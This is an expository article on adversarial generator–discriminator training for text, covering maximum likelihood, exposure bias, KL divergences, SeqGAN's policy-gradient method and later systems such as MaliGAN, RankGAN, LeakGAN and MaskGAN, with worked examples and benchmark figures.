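# Adversarial generator–discriminator training for text, and its decline

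## How text generators are trained, and the case for an adversary (to 2015)

In adversarial training for text, two neural networks learn together. The generator produces text, and the discriminator learns to distinguish it from human writing, while the generator learns to produce text that the discriminator classifies as human. Researchers borrowed the idea from image generation and published many such systems between 2016 and about 2020. None of them displaced the older method, maximum likelihood training, from which large language models still learn most of what they know. Researchers found other uses for discriminators, such as ranking a generator's outputs, and since late 2025 adversarial training has returned in the later training stages of large language models.

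The case for an adversary took shape in 2015, out of dissatisfaction with maximum likelihood.

### Predicting the next token

A text generator works with tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The image-captioning system that Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) describe in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* had a vocabulary of 8,857 words. A special token marks the end of a sequence, so that the model can stop. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is a product with one factor per token:

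$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{n=1}^{N} Q(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

A model that computes these factors one after another is autoregressive. If it gives "the" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "cat" 0.02 after "the", and "sleeps" 0.05 after "the cat", then "the cat sleeps" has probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001. In 2015 the model was usually a recurrent neural network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the prefix, the tokens so far. Its last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

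Maximum likelihood training (MLE) adjusts the network's parameters to maximize the probability it gives to real text. The loss is the sum, over every token in the corpus, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token given the tokens before it. The training program can compute the gradient of this loss without sampling from the model.

The model writes by drawing a token from its predicted distribution, appending it to the prefix and predicting again, until it draws the end token. Without retraining the model, the user can sharpen or flatten each distribution with a temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. Lowering the temperature trades variety for quality. *Language GANs Falling Short*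 (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) includes samples from one model of news text at several temperatures. At 2.0 the syntax broke down ("If you go at watch crucial characters putting awareness in Washington"). At 1.0 the sentences were grammatical but often incoherent, at 0.7 they passed for newspaper copy, and at 0 the model wrote the same sentence about a company's shares every time.

### Prefixes the model has never seen

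During training the prefix always comes from a real sentence, but during generation it consists of the model's own earlier choices. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias. One odd word could produce a prefix unlike anything in the training text and make the next prediction worse, so errors could compound as the sentence continued. Researchers measured how much damage exposure bias does only years later, but in 2015 it seemed a plausible reason for the poor quality of generated text.

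Scheduled sampling, from Bengio's group at Google, was the first popular remedy. At each step in a training sentence, the network receives the true previous token with probability ε, and otherwise a token drawn from its own predictions. An untrained network's predictions are close to random, so ε starts high and falls during training. The loss is always computed against the real next token, whichever token the network received.

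On a standard set of captioned photographs, the method raised Bengio and colleagues' BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words, from 28.8 to 30.6. Their system came first in the 2015 captioning challenge on that data. In a control run, a network that read only its own tokens from the start of training scored 11.2. Another that read uniformly random tokens in place of its own predictions scored 29.2, so a little of the gain seems to have come from noise alone rather than from practice at recovering from mistakes.

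The problem is that the target sentence stays fixed, whatever the model has written. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a real sentence, "I took a long walk", and a model that has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth real word is "walk", so the loss pushes the model to write "walk" a second time. *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) analysed the scheduled-sampling loss for sequences of two tokens and showed that the true distribution does not minimise it. If the model has the frequencies of first tokens right, the loss is lowest when its prediction for the second token is a weighted average of the correct prediction given the first token, with weight ε, and the overall frequency of second tokens, with weight 1 − ε.

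For example, take a corpus in which half the sequences are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". With ε at 0.5, the loss is lowest for a model that follows "Los" with "Angeles" three-quarters of the time and with "York" the rest, so a quarter of its output is "Los York" or "New Angeles". With ε at 0, the share is half. Statisticians call such a training method inconsistent, because neither more data nor a bigger network corrects the error. Huszár argued that, in the limit, the ideal recurrent network under this loss keeps count of its position in the sentence and ignores the words.

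Huszár could only speculate that the method won a competition because training had stopped well before convergence and passed through a good model on the way. The speech experiments in the scheduled-sampling paper fit his analysis rather well, though. In them, a network labelled short slices of audio, and reading only its own labels during training cut its error rate at test time from 46.0% to 35.8%. Bengio and colleagues explained that such a network "effectively ignores its own predictions" and relies on the sound. That is the behaviour Huszár derived. It does no harm where the audio carries the information, but a model that writes free text has only the prefix to go on.

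### Two directions of one distance

Huszár took exposure bias to be a symptom. The disease, in his view, was the likelihood objective itself, and his argument needs a way to measure how far a model's distribution Q lies from the distribution P of real text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

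The left-hand expression is forward KL, and the right-hand expression is reverse KL. Both are zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. Maximum likelihood minimises the average of −log Q(x) over real text, which equals KL(P‖Q) plus the entropy of P. Since the entropy of P does not depend on the model, this is equivalent to minimising forward KL.

The two directions of KL divergence weight errors differently. Forward KL averages over real text, so it becomes very large when the model gives real text almost no probability. The penalty is infinite at zero probability, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) derives from this that models trained by likelihood have broad coverage. Reverse KL averages over the model's output, so it becomes very large when the model writes things that real text almost never contains.

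Suppose there are only three possible texts. Real text is A with probability 0.4995, B with probability 0.4995 and a piece of nonsense with probability 0.001. Neither of two candidate models fits exactly:

| Model | A | B | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The broad model produces nonsense one time in five, 200 times the rate in real text. This barely affects its forward KL of 0.22, because forward KL weights the error by the 0.001 of real text that is nonsense. Nearly all of the 0.22 comes from A and B being somewhat too rare. The narrow model has a much higher forward KL because it almost never produces B, which makes up half of real text. Under reverse KL, the narrow model scores better. Someone who read one sample from each model would also pick the narrow one, and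 couldn't tell that B was missing.

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match P exactly, both directions lead to P. The choice matters when the model cannot match P. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single bell curve to data with several clusters. The forward-KL fit covered all the clusters and put a lot of probability on the empty space between them.

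Forward KL is also easier to minimise in practice, because it requires only samples of real text, which a corpus provides. Reverse KL requires the probability under P of sentences the model has generated, which is unknown. The situation is reversed in today's reinforcement learning of language models, where the target distribution cannot be sampled directly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrow output of models after such training to the reverse KL that the usual methods minimise.

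### A game between two networks

A way to get at the missing quantity already existed. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had proposed training an image generator G against a discriminator D that outputs the probability that its input is real. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The discriminator judges origin only; whether a text is true or sensible matters to it only so far as that helps to separate real from generated. The two networks play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, over a single quantity:

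$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

Here Q is the distribution of the generator's output. The discriminator raises this quantity by scoring real samples near 1 and generated samples near 0, and the generator lowers it by producing samples that the discriminator scores highly. In each round of training, the program draws a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones and updates the discriminator by one step. It then draws a new generated batch and updates the generator by one step, using the gradient that flows back through the discriminator.

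The best possible discriminator has a simple form. For one particular sample x, write a for P(x), b for Q(x) and y for the score D(x). The contribution of x to the sum is a log y + b log(1 − y), and setting the derivative to zero gives y = a/(a + b), that is,

$$D^*(x)=\frac{P(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)}$$

This score gives the ratio P(x)/Q(x), which equals D\*/(1 − D\*). A classifier trained only on samples can therefore estimate the ratio that reverse KL requires. When D\* is substituted back into the game, the generator minimizes −log 4 + 2·JSD(P, Q). JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is an equal mixture of P and Q. It is zero only when P and Q are identical, in which case the best discriminator outputs ½ for every input.

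The proof assumes a perfect discriminator and a generator that can adjust the probability of each sample separately. Real networks satisfy neither condition. Goodfellow and colleagues also had to change the generator's objective, which was to minimise log(1 − D). Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated samples with near certainty, so log(1 − D) barely changes as the generator changes, and the generator gets almost no gradient. They had the generator maximise log D instead, which has the same fixed point but a stronger gradient at the start.

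Their paper also warned that the generator may produce only a small part of the variety in the real data. They called this the Helvetica scenario, and it is now generally known as mode collapse. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) attributes it to the order in which the two networks are optimized. In theory, the generator should find the output distribution that does best against the strongest discriminator for that distribution. In practice, it is often optimized against the current discriminator, and the best output against any fixed discriminator is the one sample it scores highest, produced repeatedly.

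In the three-text example, the ideal discriminator against the narrow model scores A at 0.34 and B at 0.98. A gentle correction towards B would improve the generator, but a greedy one makes it write B 98% of the time. The discriminator's scores for A and B then swap, and the generator moves back towards A. The tutorial reproduces an experiment on two-dimensional data in which a generator cycles from cluster to cluster in the same way and never covers them all.

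### Why an adversary should write more naturally

Huszár limited his claim to models used only to produce samples for people to look at, such as captions, translations and dialogue. He assumed that people have an accurate sense of what real text is like, and that they find a sample unnatural to the degree that it is surprising. The quantity to minimise is then the average of −log P(x) over the model's output, where P is the distribution of real text. A model could minimise this by repeating the single most likely sentence, so he added a term that rewards variety, the entropy of the model's distribution Q. The result is exactly the reverse KL divergence, KL(Q‖P). Maximum likelihood minimises the opposite direction, KL(P‖Q), which requires the model to cover all real text. On this account, maximum likelihood models produce strange sentences because a model that cannot match real text exactly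 must also give probability to unrealistic text in order to cover it all.

Since reverse KL is not feasible as a training objective, Huszár proposed replacing it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between forward and reverse KL, and showed how to move it towards either one. Let π be the share of real samples among those the discriminator sees. The standard game sets π to ½. As π approaches 0, the corresponding divergence behaves like forward KL, and as π approaches 1, it behaves like reverse KL. (One sentence in the paper reverses these shares, but the paper's formulas match the description here.) Huszár's blog post *How to Train your Generative Models?* explains the divergence using a coin that lands heads with probability π. An observer sees a real sample on heads and a generated one on tails, and the divergence is the amount of information the sample carries about the toss.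 On this argument, adversarial training would yield more natural samples than maximum likelihood training, and changing π could make them more natural still.

Adversarial training also avoids exposure bias, because the generator learns from text it has written itself. In addition, a discriminator can learn a score from examples. This is useful for poems and open conversation, which have no equivalent of the BLEU score on which Ranzato's group could directly train a translation model.

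Some of the evidence supported Huszár. In the bell-curve experiment of Theis and colleagues, the Jensen–Shannon fit settled on one cluster and ignored the rest, much as reverse KL would. Theis and colleagues also showed that a model with high likelihood can produce mostly bad samples. If an excellent model is mixed with pure noise so that 99 samples in 100 are noise, the log-likelihood of any real example falls by at most log 100, about 4.6, which is less than 0.005 per token for a passage of a thousand tokens. But a model with good samples can also have poor likelihood. A lookup table that stores enough training images will produce convincing pictures, but its average log-likelihood on images it has not stored is poor.

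Although the Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between the two directions, minimising it can still favour the same model as maximum likelihood. In the three-text example, the standard divergence is 0.07 for the broad model, which writes nonsense a fifth of the time, and 0.19 for the narrow one, so the ordinary game also favours the broad model. The order changes only when π is pushed far towards 1: at 0.99, the values are 0.0075 for the broad model and 0.0064 for the narrow one. Huszár had not tested how such lopsided mixtures affect the stability of training.

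The most damaging evidence came a year later from Goodfellow, the method's inventor, who had himself believed that the choice of divergence explained the sharp images. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* gives two reasons for dropping that view. First, adversarial networks that minimise an approximation of forward KL, the same objective as maximum likelihood, still produce sharp images and still cover few modes. Second, reverse KL favours as many modes as the model has room for, whereas adversarial generators often cover fewer. Goodfellow concluded that a defect in the training procedure caused the generators to cover few modes, but he left the sharpness unexplained. If he was right, Huszár's account explains the weaknesses of maximum likelihood well but is a poor explanation of why adversarial training succeeds.

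### A word cannot change slightly

All of this work concerned images, or distributions in the abstract. An image generator turns random noise into pixel values through a smooth function. If making a pixel slightly darker would raise the discriminator's score, the gradient flows back through that pixel to the generator's parameters, and training adjusts them so that the next image has a slightly darker pixel.

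A text generator chooses each word by a random draw from its vocabulary. Suppose a small change in its parameters lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.31 to 0.30. The draw nearly always gives the same word as before, so the discriminator receives the same sentence and its score does not change. Occasionally the word jumps from "cat" to "dog", with no intermediate step. Either way, the score gives the generator no gradient to follow. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that when the discriminator's feedback calls for a small adjustment, "there is probably no corresponding token for such slight change" in the vocabulary.

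Huszár recommended adversarial training for generating natural-looking text, but the method could not yet produce text. He acknowledged at the end of his paper that it was unclear how to apply it to discrete models at all. Goodfellow's tutorial listed REINFORCE as one possible solution. This policy-gradient method samples whole outputs and weights each by its reward, so no gradient has to pass through the words.

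## SeqGAN: training a text generator against a discriminator (2016)

SeqGAN used REINFORCE to train a text generator on a discriminator's scores. Yu and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and University College London, released it in September 2016 and believed it was the first adversarial network for sequences of discrete tokens. Many later text GANs adopted its training loop, and most of those also used its tests.

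### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to act in steps and collect as much reward as possible. In SeqGAN, the agent is the generator, its state is the prefix, and its action is the next token. Its policy, the rule for picking actions, is the next-token distribution that every autoregressive model already has. The generator samples each token at random, but the prefix and the token together determine the next state, so adding "sleeps" to "the cat" always gives "the cat sleeps".

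The generator receives one reward per sentence, the discriminator's score D(x), when the sentence is complete. Yu and colleagues compare this to chess and Go, where a player may accept an immediate loss to get a better final result. Ranzato's group had trained on BLEU, a fixed measure, whereas a discriminator can keep learning as the generator improves.

### The policy gradient

With Q(x) again the generator's probability of writing x, the quantity to maximise is the average reward:

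$$J=\sum_x Q(x)\,D(x)$$

The sum runs over every possible sentence, so no program can compute it directly. But the generator's parameters affect only Q(x). For any given sentence, D(x) is just a number, and the gradient of J is the sum of ∇Q(x)·D(x). Since the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log Q = ∇Q/Q, we can replace ∇Q(x) with Q(x)∇log Q(x):

$$\nabla J=\sum_x Q(x)\,D(x)\,\nabla\log Q(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[D(x)\,\nabla\log Q(x)\big]$$

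The right-hand side is an average over the generator's sentences, so the training program can estimate it by sampling sentences from the generator. It contains no derivative of D, so it can be used even though a word cannot be changed by a small amount.

If a generator writes a single word, "cat" with probability 0.3 or "dog" with probability 0.7, and a discriminator scores "cat" at 0.8 and "dog" at 0.2, the average reward is 0.38. Differentiating the average reward with respect to the generator's pre-softmax score for "cat" gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.126. REINFORCE estimates this derivative by sampling. When the generator writes "cat", the update to the pre-softmax score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. When it writes "dog", the update is 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06. Neither update is close to 0.126, but their average, weighted by the probability of each word, is exactly 0.126.

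The method, REINFORCE, is much older than text GANs. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) proved that the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward. The paper also covered the case where a single reward comes at the end of an episode, as it does when a whole sentence is scored. The name stands for the update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the learning rate, the eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability, and the offset is a baseline subtracted from the reward. With a baseline of 0.38 in the example, the two updates become 0.294 and 0.054. Their average is still 0.126, but both now point in the right direction. Yu's group published their update without a baseline, and noise in the gradient became a central problem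 for later text GANs.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Text Generation*, a survey from the same Shanghai laboratory, point out that maximum likelihood training uses the same update as SeqGAN, but with the reward fixed at 1 and the sentences taken from the corpus. SeqGAN takes its sentences from the generator and uses the discriminator to weight each one.

### Credit for a single token

In the formula above, every token of a sentence gets the same weight, D(x), so a bad ending counts against a good beginning. SeqGAN gives each token a value of its own. The value V of a token is the average score of the sentences that result if the generator keeps the prefix and that token and then writes the rest. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient splits into one term per token:

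$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} V(x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\nabla\log Q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big]$$

Replacing D(x) with V leaves the average unchanged, because V is itself the average of D over all the ways the sentence could continue.

The program estimates V with Monte Carlo rollouts. Suppose the generator has written "the ship" and adds "left". The program has the generator finish the sentence four times from these three words, and the discriminator scores the results 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The value of "left" is their average, 0.25. If the completions of "the ship sank" average 0.45, training will tend to shift probability from "left" to "sank". Without a baseline, a single update raises the probability of whichever word the generator wrote, because no score is negative. Over many samples, though, a word becomes more likely only if its value exceeds the average value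 of the words the generator might write at that point.

The last token needs no rollouts because the sentence is then complete, but the rollouts for the other tokens make training slow. With four rollouts per token, a 20-token training sentence requires 76 extra endings, totaling 760 tokens, and 77 calls to the discriminator. Yu and colleagues suggest using a smaller, faster model for the rollouts where speed matters, but they used a copy of the generator in their experiments.

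Using D itself as the reward also changes the game a little. Goodfellow's generator minimised log(1 − D) or maximised log D. If the discriminator is perfect, so that D\* = P/(P + Q), SeqGAN's gradient is

$$\sum_x \frac{P(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)}\,\nabla Q(x)=-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)$$

where M is again the equal mixture of P and Q. An ideal SeqGAN therefore descends only one half of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the half that averages over real text. In the three-text example this half is 0.10 for the broad model and 0.14 for the narrow one, so the ideal game again prefers the model that maximum likelihood prefers. If a real SeqGAN drops text B in such a case, the fault probably lies with the training procedure rather than the reward, which is what Goodfellow had concluded about images.

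### The training loop

The generator is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that helps it to carry information across many tokens. The discriminator is a convolutional network, which judges the origin of complete sentences only. For 20-token sequences it has 1,720 pattern detectors. Each slides along the sentence, reads a window of between 1 and 20 tokens and passes on its strongest response, and a final layer turns these responses into a probability. Training runs as follows:

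1. Train the generator on the corpus by maximum likelihood, and copy it to serve as the rollout model.
2. Have the generator write a set of sentences, and train the discriminator to separate them from real ones.
3. Have the generator write a sentence, estimate the value of each token by rollouts, and update the generator with the policy gradient. Repeat this for a set number of generator steps.
4. Have the generator write a fresh set of sentences, as many as there are real ones, and train the discriminator on both for several passes. Repeat this for a set number of discriminator steps.
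5. Copy the new generator into the rollout model and go back to step 3, until the results stop improving.

The adversarial phase depends heavily on the maximum likelihood training that precedes it. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues cut that training to 20 epochs (passes over the training data), far short of convergence. The adversarial phase then improved the generator slowly and unstably. They attribute this to the discriminator rejecting near-random text with high confidence, so that almost every token gets the same low value and the generator cannot learn which choices were better. SeqGAN is therefore more a second stage of training after maximum likelihood than an alternative to it.

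### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so Yu and colleagues made an artificial language for which they could compute it. They filled an LSTM with random weights and called it the oracle. Its output means nothing, but every sequence has an exact probability. They drew 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens from the oracle as a training set. After training, each generator wrote 100,000 sequences, and the oracle computed how probable each one was. The average is the oracle negative log-likelihood, or oracle NLL:

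$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{oracle}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log P(x)]$$

Here P is the oracle's distribution, and a lower score is better. The measure follows Huszár's account of how people judge samples, but replaces the human reader with the oracle. It gives the average surprise of a reader who knows the language perfectly. Because it omits the entropy term that Huszár had added to reward variety, Caccia and colleagues call it "entirely blind to diversity", and a generator that repeats one very likely sequence scores very well.

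The formula covers whole sequences, but the published figures must be averages per token. *Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* (Chai, Yin and Zhang, 2023) gives the test's usual vocabulary size as 5,000. Tokens drawn evenly from that vocabulary have an average NLL of at least log 5,000, or about 8.5, so a sequence of 20 would average at least 170. The published figure for random tokens is 10.310.

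The original paper did not report a score for the oracle's own sequences. *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up from the same laboratory, reported one, which allows readers to judge the size of the gains. The right-hand column below converts each score into the probability that the oracle gives a typical token (a geometric mean).

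| Source of the sequences | Oracle NLL | Typical token |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.310 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Maximum likelihood | 9.038 | 1 in 8,400 |
| Scheduled sampling | 8.985 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Policy gradient with BLEU as the reward | 8.946 | 1 in 7,700 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 | 1 in 6,200 |
| The oracle itself | 5.750 | 1 in 310 |

SeqGAN beat every rival, and with 100,000 samples each difference was statistically significant. But its gain over maximum likelihood was small, about 9% of the distance between maximum likelihood and the oracle. On sequences of 40 tokens, the gain was less than 2% of that distance. Guo and colleagues give scores of 10.411 for maximum likelihood, 10.310 for SeqGAN and 4.071 for the oracle at that length. None of these generators came near to learning the oracle's language. Even at length 20, SeqGAN's typical token had a probability under the oracle of less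 than 1 in 5,000, the probability it would have if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely.

The comparison with BLEU is perhaps the most informative. Both systems start from maximum likelihood and learn by policy gradient with rollouts, but they use different rewards. BLEU measures overlap with the training data, while SeqGAN uses a discriminator that keeps learning. Switching from maximum likelihood to the BLEU reward gained 0.09, and switching from BLEU to the discriminator gained another 0.21. However, BLEU may have been a weak baseline. When Lu and colleagues later used it as the reward for a generator trained on real text, all the output followed a single pattern.

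Later figures for the same test agree fairly well with the original ones. Chai and colleagues list an oracle NLL of 9.05 for maximum likelihood and 8.63 for SeqGAN, although SeqGAN did worse on their measure of diversity, the NLL of real sequences under the generator (6.61 for SeqGAN, 5.96 for maximum likelihood). Individual runs seem less dependable. According to the notes to *SeqGAN-PyTorch*, an independent reimplementation, the adversarial phase sometimes lowers oracle NLL very little and sometimes raises it.

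### Keeping the two networks in balance

Yu and colleagues found that stability depended on how they divided training between the two networks. They tried four schedules on the artificial language. In one, the generator took 100 steps for every round of discriminator training, which consisted of 10 passes over one set of generated sequences. The score improved quickly at first, but the generator soon got ahead of the discriminator, whose feedback became misleading. With 30 generator steps and 30 discriminator passes, training was less unstable. With one generator step and 10 passes, it was stable. In the fourth schedule, they followed each generator step with three discriminator passes over each of five fresh sets of generated sequences, which improved the overall result further and kept training stable.

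Too strong a discriminator can nearly stop the generator from learning, although the pattern suggests that a better-trained one always helps, and the paper connects the pattern with Goodfellow's proof, which assumes a perfect discriminator. The policy gradient multiplies every update by the discriminator's score. A discriminator that recognises all generated text scores all of it close to zero, and the updates shrink to almost nothing. Guo and colleagues report that this happened in SeqGAN whenever the discriminator was much the stronger network. The failure after 20 epochs of pretraining looks like the same problem, caused by a weak generator. The algorithm therefore needs a discriminator that the generator can still sometimes fool. No formula gives the right balance between the two networks, so whoever trains the system has to find it by trial and error.

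### Poems, speeches and folk tunes

Real text has no oracle, so Yu and colleagues used human judges and BLEU. They trained on 16,394 classical Chinese quatrains, each with four lines and 20 characters, without giving the model any rules of rhyme or tone. They mixed 20 real poems with 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from a maximum likelihood model, and asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry whether a person or a machine had written each one. A poem scored 1 each time an expert attributed it to a person and 0 otherwise.

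Real poems averaged 0.6011, SeqGAN's 0.5356 and the maximum likelihood model's 0.4165. The difference between the two models was significant (p = 0.0034). By this measure SeqGAN covered almost two-thirds of the distance from maximum likelihood to human poets, compared with 9% of the distance to the oracle in the artificial language. But the experts judged about four in ten real poems to be machine-written, so 20 characters evidently gave them little evidence, and a model could come close to the human score without writing as well as a poet.

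The remaining tests used BLEU with the entire test set as the reference. A generated passage scored well if its short runs of tokens appeared anywhere in that set. The Chinese poems were scored on runs of two characters, which suit classical Chinese because most of its words have one or two characters. SeqGAN's poems scored 0.739, compared with 0.667 for the maximum likelihood model's poems and 0.746 for real ones. On 11,092 paragraphs from Barack Obama's speeches, SeqGAN scored 0.556 for runs of up to three words and 0.427 for runs of up to four, compared with 0.519 and 0.416 for the maximum likelihood model.

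The music test used 695 folk tunes, which the researchers converted into sequences of 32 piano keys, one for every 0.4 seconds. BLEU rose from 0.921 to 0.941, and the mean squared error in pitch fell from 22.38 to 20.62.

SeqGAN's advantage over maximum likelihood did not hold on longer and more varied text. Two years later Lu and colleagues, who included three members of the SeqGAN team, ran both methods on two standard collections. On short image captions, SeqGAN scored slightly higher than maximum likelihood for runs of two words (0.745 against 0.731) and slightly lower for runs of five (0.180 against 0.189). On news sentences of up to 51 words, it scored lower at every run length, including runs of two (0.724 against 0.771) and five (0.086 against 0.133). The SeqGAN caption "A couple of kids in front of a bathroom that is in a bathroom," printed by Guo and colleagues, has the same weakness,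 since every few words are good English but the caption does not make sense as a whole.

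## The successors and what each tried to repair (2016–2019)

Later researchers tried to fix three weaknesses of SeqGAN: its rewards faded as the discriminator became accurate, only complete sentences were scored, and gradients could not pass through the sampled words. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) divides the successors into those that kept reinforcement learning and those that replaced the sampled words with a continuous approximation.

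### Rewards that do not fade

Even a batch of bad sentences contains some that are less bad than others. Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, built their system, MaliGAN, on this. It turns each discriminator score into the ratio D/(1 − D) and divides by the total for the batch. For a batch of m generated sentences, the generator moves in the direction

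$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{r(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(x_j)}-b\right)\nabla\log Q(x_i),\qquad r(x)=\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}$$

where b is a baseline. Suppose the discriminator scores four sentences at 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. SeqGAN would multiply its updates by these tiny numbers. MaliGAN's weights are 0.12, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.51, and a baseline of 0.25 turns them into −0.13, −0.13, 0.00 and 0.26. Training then makes the best sentence more likely and the two worst less likely, however low the scores are. (Che and colleagues raise the baseline slowly from 0 to 1 and write that the weights cancel out at 1. By the formula as they print it, they cancel out at 1/m.)

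With an ideal discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals P(x)/Q(x), so the weighted batch is on average like a sample of real text. Che and colleagues prove that MaliGAN then follows the gradient of forward KL, which is the objective of maximum likelihood. This is an odd objective for an adversarial method, because Huszár had recommended an adversary as a way to avoid forward KL, and the corpus already supplies the real sentences that MaliGAN imitates by reweighting. Che and colleagues argue that training through a discriminator protects against overfitting, because a generator that has memorised noise in the corpus will write sentences that the discriminator can recognise.

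The reweighting cannot help with real text that the generator almost never writes, because that text does not appear in a batch. For longer sequences, MaliGAN therefore keeps the first N words of a real sentence, has the generator finish it several times, and compares only those endings with one another. N starts near the full length and falls during training. Every real opening then contributes to the update, which should reduce mode collapse.

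Che and colleagues tested MaliGAN on Chinese poems and on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. On the news text, they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each real word. Perplexity fell from 138.2 with maximum likelihood to 123.8 with MaliGAN. Like forward KL, perplexity penalises a generator that assigns low probability to some of the real text.

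Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, changed the discriminator's question. Their RankGAN has a ranker that compares a sentence s with others by their similarity to a human-written reference sentence u. A network turns each sentence into a feature vector y, and the reward for s is

$$R(s)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\frac{e^{\gamma\cos(y_s,\,y_u)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\gamma\cos(y_{s'},\,y_u)}}\right]$$

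The sum runs over s and the sentences that compete with it, and γ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the score. The ranker learns features that place human sentences closer to the references than generated ones, while the generator learns to write sentences that outrank the human ones. The ranker is still trained to tell human sentences from generated ones, but it scores them relative to each other. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the reward cannot fall below about 0.12 when γ is 1 and there is one competitor. This keeps the updates from vanishing, but they are useful only to the extent that the ranker scores sentences differently.

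RankGAN's oracle NLL on the artificial language was 8.247, against 8.736 for SeqGAN. It also had higher BLEU scores on Chinese poems, image captions and *Romeo and Juliet*. Readers who graded captions from 1 to 10 gave RankGAN 4.61, SeqGAN 3.44 and human writers 6.42, but they saw no captions from a maximum likelihood model. Lin and colleagues wrote that their objective could increase "the diversity of the wording", but they reported no measure of diversity.

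### Guidance at every word

LeakGAN, by Guo and colleagues, gives the generator the discriminator's internal features as well as its score. The discriminator computes these features, a long vector, before it computes a probability, and LeakGAN passes the vector to the generator after every token. The name refers to this leak, since the generator in an ordinary adversarial game never receives the features.

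The generator has two parts. A network called the Manager reads the features of the unfinished sentence and outputs a goal, which is a direction in the space of features. Another network, the Worker, combines the last few goals with its own reading of the words and picks the next token. The Manager learns to set goals that match the way the features move over the next four tokens, with more weight on sentences that the discriminator scores highly. The Worker receives its own reward at every token:

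$$r_t=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\left(f_t-f_{t-i},\;g_{t-i}\right)$$

Here f is the feature vector, g is the goal and c is 4. The reward is high if the sentence's feature vector has moved in the direction of the recent goals, so the Worker gets a reward before the sentence is finished.

Guo and colleagues dealt with fading scores by replacing each score with a function of its rank in the batch. In a batch of 64, the best sentence receives 0.997 and the worst 0.002, whatever the discriminator's original scores were. They also added maximum likelihood training to the adversarial phase to counter mode collapse, for example one epoch after every 15 adversarial epochs.

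LeakGAN's gains were much larger than SeqGAN's. On the artificial language, LeakGAN closed 61% of the gap between maximum likelihood and the oracle at 20 tokens and 51% at 40 tokens, compared with about 9% and less than 2% for SeqGAN. When 62 people judged news sentences, they took LeakGAN's for human writing 55% of the time, SeqGAN's 24% and real ones 65%. LeakGAN was already ahead of the other models at the end of pretraining, so some of the gain came from its architecture rather than from adversarial training. Guo and colleagues also sampled at a lower temperature when generating text than when training, which by itself raises quality but reduces variety. They reported no measure of variety, so readers couldn't tell how much had been lost.

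*MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) made the task itself easier to score by deleting part of a real text and having the generator fill the gap from left to right, with the words on both sides in view. The discriminator estimates the probability that each word is the original one. It also needs a record of which words were left in place. Given only "the director director guided the series", it cannot determine which "director" the generator added, since the original might have read "the associate director guided" or "the director expertly guided".

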